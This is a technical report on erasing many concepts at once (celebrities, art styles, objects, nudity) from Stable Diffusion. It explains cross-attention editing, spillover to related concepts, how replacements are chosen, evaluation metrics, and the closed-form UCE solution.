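# Erasing many concepts at once from text-to-image diffusion models while keeping related concepts intact

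## How a text prompt steers a diffusion model, and why concepts overlap inside it

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that generates an image from a written description, called the prompt. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images from the web, so the models can draw many things that people have good reason to object to, such as a living painter's style, a real person's face, a studio's cartoon character, or nudity. Concept erasure means altering a trained model so that it no longer draws chosen things, called target concepts. Erasing one target is manageable, but erasing a hundred at once is harder, mainly because the edits can damage neighbouring concepts, which resemble a target in meaning, appearance or wording but were not meant to be removed. For example, erasing Bill Clinton can make the model worse at drawing Bill Murray. This damage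 is called spillover, and it results from how the prompt guides image generation.

Most experiments in the field use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Its last stage of training took 225,000 steps on images of 512 by 512 pixels, according to Hugging Face's *stable diffusion* page. Researchers have presumably stayed with this old model so that they can compare new results with earlier ones. *eval-unlearn* (September 2026), a benchmark for erasure methods, still lists Stable Diffusion 2 and its successor SDXL as future work.

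### The alternatives to erasing after training

The most obvious way to prevent unwanted images is to remove them from the training data and retrain the model. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that retraining Stable Diffusion takes over 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, which cost about $600,000 when the developers first did it. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained without explicit images, but when Lu and colleagues ran it on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, a nudity detector still flagged 586 exposed body parts, only somewhat fewer than the 743 for version 1.4. In the same test, the edit introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), which takes less than a minute to calculate, reduced version 1.4's count to 182. Gandikota and colleagues also point to cases where filtering out one kind of undesired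 content exposed another, or filtering out toxic content introduced new biases.

Checking the output takes much less compute. Stable Diffusion ships with a safety checker that returns a black image when it detects something unsafe. But the model's code and weights are public, so anyone can delete the check. Users who control the code can also remove steering that keeps the model away from a concept during generation. Both methods work reasonably well for a company that keeps the model on its own servers, so the case for changing the weights is strongest for models that people download.

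Artists can cloak a picture before posting it by adding faint perturbations that make it hard for a model to imitate. This doesn't protect work that is already online. Editing the model's weights covers that work too, and the edit is included in every copy of the model file. However, people have recovered supposedly erased concepts often enough that erasure needs to be tested separately.

### From noise to image

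Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide Stable Diffusion into three parts. An autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors. The U-Net, a network between the two, does the generating and has been trained only to predict noise.

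During training, the developers take the latent $z_0$ of a real image and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The timestep $t$ sets how noisy the latent is, from almost clean near $t=0$ to almost pure noise near the maximum, here 1,000. The U-Net receives $z_t$, the timestep and the text vectors $c$, and training minimises the squared error of its noise prediction, $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|^2$. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, applies the network repeatedly (50 times is common), subtracting a little of the predicted noise each time, and then decodes the final latent.

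At each of these steps the U-Net makes two guesses, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

This method is called classifier-free guidance, and $w$ is typically 7.5. To prepare for it, the developers blanked 10% of the captions during training. The prompt affects the picture only through the difference in brackets. If a model edited to erase a painter makes the same guess for the painter's name as for an empty prompt, no value of $w$ will restore the name's effect on the picture.

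### Keys and values

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes from CLIP, a model that matches captions with images. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts them into 77 fixed positions. A start token comes first, followed by the prompt's tokens, and copies of an end-of-text token fill the remaining positions. The encoder then produces one vector, called an embedding, for each position.

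The embeddings enter the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each such layer has two matrices for text, and they turn every embedding $c_i$ into a key and a value:

$$k_i = W_k c_i, \qquad v_i = W_v c_i$$

A third matrix turns each patch of the half-finished image into a query $q$. The layer compares the query with all the keys, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights:

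$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A\,V$$

Here $K$ and $V$ stack the keys and values of all 77 positions, and $d$ is a scaling constant. So a token's key determines which parts of the image the token affects, and its value what the token contributes there.

Experiments show this division between keys and values, and values seem to carry more of the content. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced one prompt's end-of-text embeddings with another's, either only where the layer computes keys or only where it computes values. When the swap affected only the keys, the image still followed the original prompt closely (a text-image similarity of 0.31, against 0.19 for the second prompt). When it affected only the values, the image matched the second prompt slightly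 better (0.26 against 0.25). *ConceptSplit* (2025), which is about teaching a model new subjects, reports that changing the keys makes the attention maps noisy, so its method trains only the values. But when Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities, training keys and values together worked better than training either alone.

Most erasure methods edit only these two matrices. They turn text into the keys and values through which it affects the image, and because they are linear maps, one can calculate a good edit with ordinary least squares. The practice goes back to *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022), which aimed to add new concepts to a model. Its analysis let every weight in the network change, found that the cross-attention layers played a significant role, and settled on training only the key and value matrices there. *Textual Localization* (2024) later compared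 the matrices inside those layers and found that $W_v$ changed most.

Cross-attention is also convenient to edit because the text embeddings stay the same from the first layer to the last while the image gathers information from them. An editor therefore knows exactly which vectors each matrix will receive. Newer models lack this advantage. *Padding Tone* (2025) explains that in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, text and image pass through attention together and both change at every layer.

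### One matrix for every concept

The same matrix $W_v$ multiplies every embedding of every prompt, and none of its rows or entries is specific to Van Gogh. An edit made for one embedding therefore applies to the others too.

Suppose the editor wants the embedding $c$ of a single target to produce a new value $v^*$, for instance the value that the word "art" used to produce. The smallest change to the matrix that achieves this, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

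$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^* - W c)\,c^{\top}}{c^{\top}c}$$

Now a different embedding $c'$ comes in, belonging to a painter whom nobody meant to touch. Its value shifts by

$$\Delta W\,c' = (v^* - W c)\,\frac{c^{\top}c'}{c^{\top}c}$$

The bracket is the whole displacement intended for the target, and the fraction is the share of it that the bystander receives. For two embeddings of equal length, that share is the cosine of the angle between them. At a cosine of 0.7, the second painter receives 70% of the displacement, in the same direction. Only an embedding at right angles to the target is unaffected.

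This overlap can come from meaning, as with two Impressionists, or from wording, as with two men called Bill. TIME, an earlier editing method, discouraged all changes to the matrix equally. Gandikota and colleagues say that using it to make the model draw female doctors might also make the model's teachers female. Their own method adds an explicit list of concepts whose outputs should not change.

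The problem grows with the number of targets because each one adds its own displacement. Some of these cancel out. But if a hundred painters' names are all replaced with "art", the displacements share a direction, and a painter whose embedding overlaps slightly with each of the hundred can be displaced a long way. Some overlap is unavoidable, because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and these models draw far more concepts than that.

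### How a word's meaning leaks into the rest of the prompt

Treating a concept as one vector, as we have so far, is too simple. CLIP's text encoder builds each embedding from the token at that position and all the tokens before it, so the embeddings after a name also carry some information about that name. Lu and colleagues demonstrated this with a prompt containing the word "puppy". When they replaced that word's embedding with the embedding of the final end-of-text token, the model still drew a puppy. The other words of the prompt stayed in place, so they may also have contributed to the puppy.

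Yi and colleagues separated the two sources more cleanly, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They first filled every position after the start token with an end-of-text embedding, and the images still showed what the original text described. They then set one set of embeddings to zero at a time and scored the results on a test in which a second model answers questions about the image ("a bird?", "a blue bird?"). The full prompt scored 0.90. Zeroing the word embeddings lowered the score to 0.75, and zeroing the end-of-text embeddings lowered it to 0.54.

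They also took 3,000 pairs of prompts, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", and swapped the end-of-text embeddings within each pair. On average, the pictures matched the prompt that supplied the end-of-text embeddings better than the one that supplied the words. The objects mostly came from the end-of-text embeddings, but a colour named in the words sometimes still appeared.

End tokens are influential partly because they outnumber the words in a short prompt, filling most of the 77 positions. When Yi and colleagues repeated the words to fill more of those positions, the words regained influence. The other reason is that CLIP's training compares images with the embedding at the end-of-text position, so the caption's meaning gathers there. *Padding Tone* measured how much of that meaning a single end token holds in two later models. With everything else neutralised, the similarity between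 image and prompt fell only from 0.33 to 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2, and from 0.34 to 0.30 in SDXL. The padding in the remaining positions hardly mattered in either model. For models where padding does matter, *STEDiff* (2026) cites earlier findings that the padded embeddings are too entangled with one another for anyone to adjust a single concept in isolation.

An edit that changes only the embedding of the name therefore leaves several copies of the concept in the prompt, which is why the method of Lu and colleagues starts with the words around the target. But these copies are in the embeddings of ordinary words and the end token, which also appear in other prompts, so by the arithmetic above, removing the copies affects many of those prompts too.

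### Early steps and late steps

Over the 50 or so denoising steps, the broad layout of the picture appears first and the fine detail last. Large smooth shapes are stronger signals in natural images than fine textures, so added noise hides the textures early and the shapes only near the end. Generation runs this process backwards and recovers the shapes first. Yi and colleagues saw this in the attention maps, where the region belonging to each word already had a recognisable outline after about ten of the 50 steps.

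Lu and colleagues apply the same idea to people. When a prompt requests a portrait of Paul Walker or Paul Wesley, the first steps form a vague face that could be anybody's. The face becomes recognisable as one of the two men only after a turning point. An edit that disturbs the early steps could therefore damage portraits of anyone named Paul, so they concentrate training on timesteps between 200 and 400 of the 1,000, when the latent is already fairly clean. In their test with 100 erased celebrities, a face recogniser identified 85% of the pictures of celebrities who were meant to be kept, compared with 62% when training drew on all timesteps equally. Concentrating the training also erased the targeted celebrities more thoroughly.

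Lu and colleagues' explanation is less certain. Timesteps 200 to 400 fall within the last 20 of 50 sampling steps, and Yi and colleagues found that the prompt has almost no effect by then. When they removed it for those 20 steps, the images were nearly identical to the normal ones, with an image similarity of 0.996 over 30,000 everyday captions. Such captions mention few celebrities, and a general similarity score could miss a changed face. But Yi and colleagues also tested a system that generates images of a given person from a reference photograph. In the examples they show, the faces kept their details when both the photograph and the prompt were removed at the same point. This suggests that identity is settled earlier than Lu and colleagues assume. Their training schedule may help for another reason. $W_k$ and $W_v$ are the same matrices at every step, so an edit trained on nearly clean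 images also affects the first steps, before the face has a particular identity.

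## Specifying the job with an erase list, replacement concepts and success measures

Every prompt passes through the same two matrices, so an editor has to decide what should change and how much side damage is tolerable before calculating anything. The editor lists the concepts to erase (the erase set, $E$), chooses what the model should draw instead of each one, and decides how to measure the result.

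### People, objects, styles and unsafe content

Celebrities are the easiest targets to specify because a name identifies one face and a face recogniser can score the generated images. The usual recogniser is the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, an open-source classifier. It recognises only the celebrities it was trained on, so anyone erasing a private individual would first need a recogniser for that person.

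Classifiers can score everyday objects too, but an object usually goes by several names. Lu and colleagues test synonyms mainly on objects, because celebrities mostly lack agreed synonyms. After they erased "automobile" with Gandikota and colleagues' editing method, CLIP still detected an automobile in 4.73% of images prompted with that word and 37.25% of images prompted with a synonym. Erasing a word therefore doesn't always erase the concept, so the editor has to decide how many of the concept's names to include in the erase list.

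An artist's name is as specific as an actor's, but the style it refers to has no clear boundary. No test can settle when a hazy painting of water lilies is no longer in Monet's style. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) found no reliable detector for styles. They also rejected human judges as expensive, slow and easily biased, and instead measured the similarity between picture and prompt.

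Styles may also be harder to remove. In *SELECT* (2025, revised 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues erased about 300 concepts, one at a time, using the closed-form edit from *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). For each concept, they then copied the 16 edited cross-attention modules into the original model one at a time and recorded how much each weakened the target. On average, a single module accounted for 72% of the total effect for celebrities, 24% for styles and 26% for objects. They also tried seven kinds of replacement for every concept. On average, 7% of the signal remained for a celebrity, compared with 86% for a style and 81% for an object.

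The second gap is probably exaggerated, because the categories seem to be scored with different measures. The published averages imply that the unedited model scored about 0.95 on celebrities, which suggests recogniser accuracy, and about 0.3 on styles and objects, which suggests CLIP similarity. CLIP similarity stays well above zero even when the picture shows something else. Within each category, where the measure is presumably the same, concepts with more widely spread effects still kept somewhat more of their signal (correlations of 0.37 to 0.41).

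No fixed list of words covers unsafe content. Lu and colleagues erased "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", but a prompt can produce a nude picture without using any of these words. Researchers therefore test with I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), the set of 4,703 prompts on which Stable Diffusion 2.1 did poorly. A detector called NudeNet then searches the pictures for exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. Researchers commonly count detections that score above 0.6.

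These counts can mislead, partly because I2P also contains violent and racist material, which NudeNet doesn't detect. Of the 743 body parts that Lu and colleagues counted for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 381 were armpits, bellies and feet. Their method, MACE, cut the total to 111 but left the count for male genitalia at seven. Zhang and colleagues counted 647 body parts for the same unedited model at the same threshold, so totals can differ by about a hundred between laboratories.

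The choice of threshold can also change which method ranks higher. Bui and colleagues report the share of 4,703 pictures that show any exposed body part. At a threshold of 0.5, Gandikota and colleagues' edit did worse than ESD, an early fine-tuning method (3.42% against 2.36%). At 0.7 it did slightly better (0.68% against 0.74%), a difference of about three pictures.

### What the model should draw instead

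Most methods need a replacement concept for the model to draw when a user asks for the target. Lu and colleagues want the result to look natural and to belong to the target's wider category, if there is one. Li and colleagues give the example of replacing Snoopy with "dog". A prompt for Snoopy in a garden should then produce a dog in a garden, which is close to what the user wanted. But someone has to choose the wider category for each target, and not every target has an obvious one.

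Using a generic term as the replacement avoids that work. Li and colleagues used "person" for every celebrity and "art" for every painter. The empty prompt requires no choice at all, because it makes the model behave as if the user hadn't mentioned the target. They used it for nudity and apparently, in the experiments, for Snoopy too. ESD instead pushes the model away from the target without specifying a replacement. When Lu and colleagues erased celebrities this way, a smaller share of the pictures contained a face.

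Bui and colleagues tested how much the choice of replacement concept matters. They took 25 classes from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, in five groups of related things, such as five breeds of dog or five kinds of vehicle. In each group they erased one class seven times, with a different replacement each time: a synonym, two close relatives, the parent category, two unrelated things and the empty prompt. They generated 500 pictures per class and checked whether the right label was among an ImageNet classifier's top five predictions.

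Synonyms did the least damage to other classes but also erased the target least effectively, since "waste collection vehicle" still produces a garbage truck. Unrelated replacements did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Among the replacements that erased the target effectively, a close relative, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer, preserved the other classes best in all five groups. This fits the vector picture from the previous section, in which a shorter displacement affects other concepts less.

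Choosing a relative by hand for every target doesn't scale, so Bui and colleagues built the search into training. Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), solves

$$\min_{\theta'}\ \mathbb{E}_{c_e\in E}\ \max_{c_t}\Big[\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_\theta(c_t)\|^2+\lambda\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_t)-\epsilon_\theta(c_t)\|^2\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\theta'$ for the edited ones, $c_e$ for a target, $c_t$ for its replacement and $\lambda$ for the balance between the terms. The inner maximisation picks the replacement. A synonym makes the first term small, so the search avoids it. The second term is large for concepts that the edit disturbs, and those tend to be close relatives of the target. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights so that the target turns into the replacement while the replacement itself stays as it was. The replacement can be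 a blend of several words. For nudity, the search passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy".

After AGE erased five of ten easy ImageNet classes at once, a classifier still recognised the other five in 73.6% of pictures, close to the 78.0% for the unedited model. The figure was 55.2% for the best competing method and 23.4% for the edit of Gandikota and colleagues. AGE differs from these methods in more than its replacement concepts, so the improvement can't be attributed to those alone.

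### SELECT and sibling concepts

Zhang and colleagues better isolated the effect of the replacement by holding the editing algorithm fixed. They compared five types of replacement on ten targets, including a cat, the Eiffel Tower and Mickey Mouse. The percentages are average losses relative to the unedited model.

| Replacement | Examples for "cat" | Target suppressed | Damage to neighbours | Damage across a wider pool |
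|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps with the target | kitten, house cat | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Looks similar | tiger, lynx | 10.1% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Generic or empty | animal, empty prompt | 12.9% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Sibling | rabbit, wolf | 15.5% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Unrelated | chair, airplane | 25.3% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

Sibling replacements suppressed the target more than generic ones did and caused slightly less damage, though the difference in damage is small for ten targets. Unrelated replacements suppressed the target most, but they did nearly twice as much damage to neighbouring concepts as generic ones, whereas Bui and colleagues found them no worse than the empty prompt. The generic row averages words like "animal" with the empty prompt, which may hide the damage the empty prompt does.

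A sibling here has the same parent category as the target but excludes its defining attributes, so a poodle qualifies for a corgi and a Welsh corgi doesn't. SELECT finds siblings in three stages. A large language model proposes candidates. BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanked-out words, then screens them for shared associations. For "blood" these associations include "red", "wound" and "stain", and the worry is that such words in a prompt could bring the erased concept back. If $S(x)$ is the average probability that BERT gives to the target's associated words in sentences about $x$, the score of candidate $a$ for target $c$ is

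$$U(a,c)=\frac{S(a)}{S(c)}$$

SELECT keeps the candidates with the lowest scores, then substitutes each one for the target in ordinary prompts. To check how natural the new prompts are, it divides the perplexity of the original prompt (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text) by that of the new one. The candidate with the highest average ratio becomes the replacement. The runners-up join the protected set $P$, which lists the concepts the edit should keep. For the corgi, SELECT chose a dachshund as the replacement and protected the poodle, beagle, basset hound, chihuahua and pug.

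The screening takes little compute because it needs no trial edits. It also doesn't use the image model, so it relies on words having similar associations in BERT and Stable Diffusion.

In a test on nine objects with SPEED as the editing algorithm, CLIP recognised the target in 0.5% of pictures with SELECT, compared with 35.6% when the replacement was "ground" and 45.9% when it was the empty prompt. Recognition of neighbours stayed between 91% and 93% in all three. However, "ground" is a weak baseline for a cat or a banana, and the test left out parent categories such as "animal" or "fruit". The protected sets also differed. When the target was a cat, SELECT protected raccoons, lions and tigers, while the other two versions protected things like pianos and toasters.

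Siblings are harder to handle when the erase list is long. SELECT replaces a cat with a dog and a dog with a cat. A closed-form edit takes the replacement's output from the original model, so erasing both animals at once with these replacements would swap them. SELECT rejects candidates that conflict with another target, but such conflicts are common in lists of 100 celebrities or painters. For those lists, Zhang and colleagues dropped sibling protection and used a fixed protected set of 100 names.

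When SPEED was used to erase 100 celebrities, replacing their names with SELECT's choices instead of "a person" lowered the share of targets still recognised from 24.2% to 12.7%, while recognition of the people to be kept fell by 0.6 points. Under MACE, "a person" already left only 2.49% of targets recognisable. SELECT reduced this to 1.57%, but recognition of the people to be kept fell by about two points. For a long list of people, "a person" is therefore a reasonable default if the method erases strongly.

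The details of the replacement mattered more for nudity. When Zhang and colleagues erased nudity with SPEED, they counted 265 exposed body parts with the empty prompt as the replacement, 75 with "a person wearing clothes" and 15 with descriptions of a gardener, one of which mentioned overalls and long sleeves. The gardener descriptions changed everyday pictures more than "a person wearing clothes" did, and the empty prompt changed them most.

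A sibling concept that works well technically as a replacement can also defeat the purpose of the edit. SELECT replaces Spider-Man with Batman, which does little damage to the model but gives the user another company's character. If the edit is for copyright reasons, a generic costumed hero would be safer, even if it disturbed more related concepts.

### What the measures capture

Lu and colleagues judge an erasure by three criteria. Efficacy is how fully the target disappears when a prompt names it, generality is how fully it disappears when the prompt uses a synonym instead, and specificity is how well the model still generates everything else. Researchers estimate these with a few standard measures.

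Classifier accuracy is the share of pictures in which a recogniser finds the requested concept. It should be low for targets and high for everything else. Low accuracy on targets doesn't show that the pictures are any good, because noise counts as a successful erasure. When Li and colleagues erased 50 celebrities with SPM, a method based on small trained adapters, recognition fell to 0% for both the targets and the people to be kept, because the model was producing noise. Accuracy can also miss milder damage, since a face may change noticeably and still be recognisable.

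The CLIP score is the cosine between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the picture, usually multiplied by 100. It can be used for styles and other concepts that have no detector. Its range in practice is narrow, and a lower score for a target doesn't necessarily mean a better erasure. Prompts for Snoopy scored 28.51 in the unedited model, 23.50 after SPEED and 18.38 after RECE, another closed-form edit. But the 30 people Li and colleagues asked judged Snoopy gone in 98.20% of SPEED's pictures and 98.93% of RECE's. RECE had sometimes replaced the dog with an empty landscape, which lowers the score further without removing any more of Snoopy.

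The score for the targets is also misleading on its own. In Lu and colleagues' test with 100 artists to erase and 100 to keep, one version of ESD had the lowest score on the erased artists, 19.66. But its score on the artists to be kept fell from 28.90 to 19.55, so it had damaged both groups' styles about equally. Lu and colleagues therefore subtract the erased score from the kept score, which gives $-0.11$ for ESD and $5.99$ for MACE.

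Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two collections of pictures. A network called Inception turns each picture into a list of features, and FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of these features:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID means two sets of images are more alike, but papers differ in which sets they compare. Lu and colleagues use captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and give the unedited model a score of 14.04, so they must be comparing its images with the real photographs. MACE scored 12.71 after erasing 100 styles, apparently better than the original model, and Lu and colleagues treat any value in a reasonable range as acceptable. Li and colleagues compare the edited model's images with the unedited model's, so a high value does mean that the output changed.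 They also use 1,000 captions instead of 30,000, and small samples inflate FID. The two kinds of score therefore shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

FID can detect changes that the CLIP score misses. After RECE erased Snoopy, the CLIP score for Hello Kitty was 27.78, almost the same as the original 27.77, but the FID was 32.35, compared with 21.74 after SPEED. However, an FID calculated only on everyday captions can look fine even when images of related concepts have got worse, because those captions seldom mention them.

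LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) uses a network's features to compare pairs of pictures, one from each model, made from the same prompt and starting noise. A score of zero means no difference. Bui and colleagues use it only as a supplement, because it measures change but doesn't show whether a particular concept is present. In their test with five artists, AGE changed the erased styles slightly more than a rival method did (0.80 against 0.78), yet the rival's lower CLIP score (21.57 against 22.44) suggested that it had erased them better. LPIPS can also give a good portrait a worse score because the pose is different.

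### The celebrity test and the harmonic mean

Lu and colleagues designed the test that later papers most often reuse for long lists. They chose 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws recognisably, put 100 on the erase list and kept the other 100. Some pairs are deliberately difficult, such as Bill Clinton (erased) and Bill Murray (kept), who share a first name. They erased 1, 5, 10 and 100 people, generated portraits from both groups and ran the GIPHY detector on them. Li and colleagues use five prompts, including a sketch, an oil painting and an official photo, and generate 500 pictures per group. In Lu and colleagues' run, the unedited model scored 93.88% on the people to be kept, which is the realistic ceiling.

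In the versions by both Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, the 100 people to be kept are also the protected set. The test therefore measures how well an edit preserves the people it was set up to protect, but not how it affects celebrities on neither list. Benchmarks such as EraseBench try to fill that gap.

Scores for the same method also vary between laboratories. Li and colleagues report that SPEED left 5.87% of targets and 85.54% of the others recognisable. When Zhang and colleagues ran SPEED with almost the same replacement ("a person" instead of "person"), they got 24.2% and 89.3%. A lead of a few points between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better, unless the same team ran both.

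To rank methods by one number, Lu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the share erased and the share kept:

$$H=\frac{2}{(1-\mathrm{Acc}_e)^{-1}+\mathrm{Acc}_s^{-1}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_e$ is the detector's accuracy on erased people and $\mathrm{Acc}_s$ its accuracy on kept people. MACE left 4.31% of the erased celebrities recognisable and 84.56% of the kept ones:

$$H=\frac{2}{1/0.9569+1/0.8456}=\frac{2}{1.0450+1.1826}=0.8978$$

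Written as a percentage, that is 89.78. When Li and colleagues ran the edit of Gandikota and colleagues on the same task, the detector recognised none of the erased celebrities, but only 20.92% of the kept ones:

$$H=\frac{2}{1/1+1/0.2092}=\frac{2}{1+4.7801}=0.3460$$

An ordinary average would have given this second model a score of about 60, even though it erased most of the people it was supposed to keep along with those it was supposed to erase. The harmonic mean is 34.60 because it gives more weight to the smaller of the two shares.

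A single combined score doesn't show whether an edit failed to erase its targets or damaged other concepts. Lu and colleagues tested two incomplete versions of MACE that scored about the same. The first scored 46.72, leaving 67.79% of the targets recognisable and keeping 85.05% of the other concepts. The second scored 48.66, leaving only 0.08% of the targets recognisable but keeping just 32.16% of the other concepts. A company facing a lawsuit over one actor's face and a company selling celebrity portraits would choose different versions, so anyone commissioning an edit should set separate limits for the share of targets left recognisable and the share of other concepts kept.

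## Calculating all the edits in one step

A formula can calculate the new weights from a list of target concepts, a replacement for each, and a list of concepts to protect. Gandikota and colleagues call their version Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the method whose scores appear earlier in this report. UCE treats a hundred erasures as a single least-squares problem, like fitting a line to scattered points. Many later closed-form methods start from its objective and change a term or add a constraint.

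### The objective and its solution

Take one key or value matrix and call its original weights $W_0$. For each target $c_i$ in the erase set $E$, the desired output is $v_i^*=W_0c_i^*$, which is what the original matrix produces for the replacement $c_i^*$. Each concept $c_j$ in the protected set $P$ should keep its old output, $W_0c_j$. UCE picks the matrix $W$ that comes closest to all of this at once:

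$$\min_W\ \sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i-v_i^*\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j-W_0c_j\|^2$$

The first sum measures how far each target still is from its replacement, and the second measures how far each protected concept has moved. Because the errors are squared, one large error adds more to the total than several small errors of the same combined size.

The expression is quadratic in $W$, so its minimum lies where the derivative is zero:

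$$\sum_{c_i\in E}(Wc_i-v_i^*)\,c_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}(Wc_j-W_0c_j)\,c_j^{\top}=0$$

Moving everything that contains $W$ to the left gives

$$W A=\sum_{c_i\in E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+W_0\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top},\qquad A=\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}$$

and multiplying by the inverse of $A$ gives the answer:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+W_0\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)A^{-1}$$

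The calculation needs no images and no training loop. The editor repeats it for the key and value matrices in every cross-attention layer.

Subtracting $W_0A$ from both sides before inverting shows what the protected set does:

$$\Delta W=\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}(v_i^*-W_0c_i)\,c_i^{\top}\Big)A^{-1}$$

The bracket sums the targets' displacements. The single-edit formula in the first section has the same form, with the number $c^{\top}c$ in place of $A$. Protected concepts appear only in $A^{-1}$, so they add no displacement, but they shift the targets' displacements away from directions in which the protected embeddings have large components.

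The solution has another useful form. Every desired output is $W_0$ times some embedding, so $W_0$ factors out:

$$W=W_0M,\qquad M=\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}c_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)A^{-1}$$

$M$ depends only on the text embeddings. All the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 receive the same embeddings, so $M$ is the same for the keys and values in every layer. The edited model therefore behaves exactly like the original model with one extra step, which multiplies each text embedding by $M$ before the U-Net receives it. UCE's effect on a bystander is determined by where $M$ maps the bystander's embedding.

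### A worked example in two dimensions

Let $W_0$ be the identity matrix, so that each output equals its embedding. The target is $(1,0)$ and its replacement is $(0,1)$. Two neighbours, $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, lie between them. All four vectors have length one, and the neighbours' cosines with the target are 0.8 and 0.6.

| Protected | Target ends at | First neighbour ends at | Second neighbour ends at |
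|---|---|---|---|
| Neither neighbour | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) | (0, 1.4) |
| First neighbour | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.07, 0.33) |
| Both neighbours | (0.07, 0.93) | (0.59, 0.81) | (0.76, 0.64) |

Without protection, the smallest change that erases the target moves the two neighbours 80% and 60% as far as it moves the target. Both neighbours land on the same point, in the direction of the replacement, so the model can no longer tell them apart.

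Protecting the first neighbour solves the problem for that neighbour. Two independent vectors determine a two-by-two matrix completely, and here the matrix is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&4/3\\1&-1/3\end{pmatrix}$$

It erases the target exactly and leaves the first neighbour unchanged. The second neighbour, which is on neither list, moves to about $(1.07,0.33)$, away from the replacement and towards the target's old output. Its cosine similarity with that old output rises from 0.60 to 0.95. The equivalent in a real model would be a prompt for an actor on neither list starting to produce someone who looks like the erased actor.

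This happens because the second neighbour equals 1.33 times the first neighbour minus 0.47 times the target. Any linear map that fixes the first neighbour and sends the target to its replacement therefore also determines where the second neighbour goes. The second neighbour moves the wrong way because the target's coefficient is negative.

Protecting both neighbours puts three conditions on a matrix that can meet only two, so the formula compromises:

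$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0.96\\0.96&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.07&0.89\\0.93&0.11\end{pmatrix}$$

The total squared error over the three vectors falls from 0.44 to 0.15, the lowest any edit can achieve. But the target keeps a trace of its old output, and the first neighbour is preserved less well than when it was the only one protected. The two neighbours, both people on the protected list, have nearly swapped places. The first is now almost exactly where the second began, and the second is close to where the first began.

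Weighting the two sums differently can shift the compromise but can't remove it. If the neighbours count ten times as much as the target, the target moves only about halfway, to $(0.44,0.56)$, and the neighbours still drift to $(0.67,0.73)$ and $(0.69,0.71)$. If the target counts ten times as much, it reaches $(0.01,0.99)$, and the neighbours end up slightly further from their original positions than with equal weights. When the vectors overlap, protecting any concept interferes with erasing the target and with protecting the other concepts.

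With real embeddings, a single matrix can handle more concepts exactly. Each embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 entries, so the limit is 768 concepts, provided that none of their embeddings is a linear combination of the others. But even an exact solution can move an unlisted concept a long way, as in the second row of the table, especially when the listed embeddings point in similar directions.

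### TIME and the directions that nobody listed

The inverse of $A$ exists only if the listed embeddings together span the whole space, and each concept adds at most one new direction. With 100 targets and 100 protected concepts, the embeddings span at most 200 of the 768 dimensions. To span the rest, Gandikota and colleagues also protect the coordinate directions, the vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Giving each a weight of $\lambda$ adds a multiple of the identity matrix, $\lambda I$, to $A$. It also adds a third term to the objective, $\lambda\|W-W_0\|_F^2$, which penalises the sum of squared changes to the matrix entries. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which builds its own method on UCE, writes the objective with all three terms. When *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) runs UCE for comparison, it gives the first two terms a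 weight of 1 and sets $\lambda$ to 0.5.

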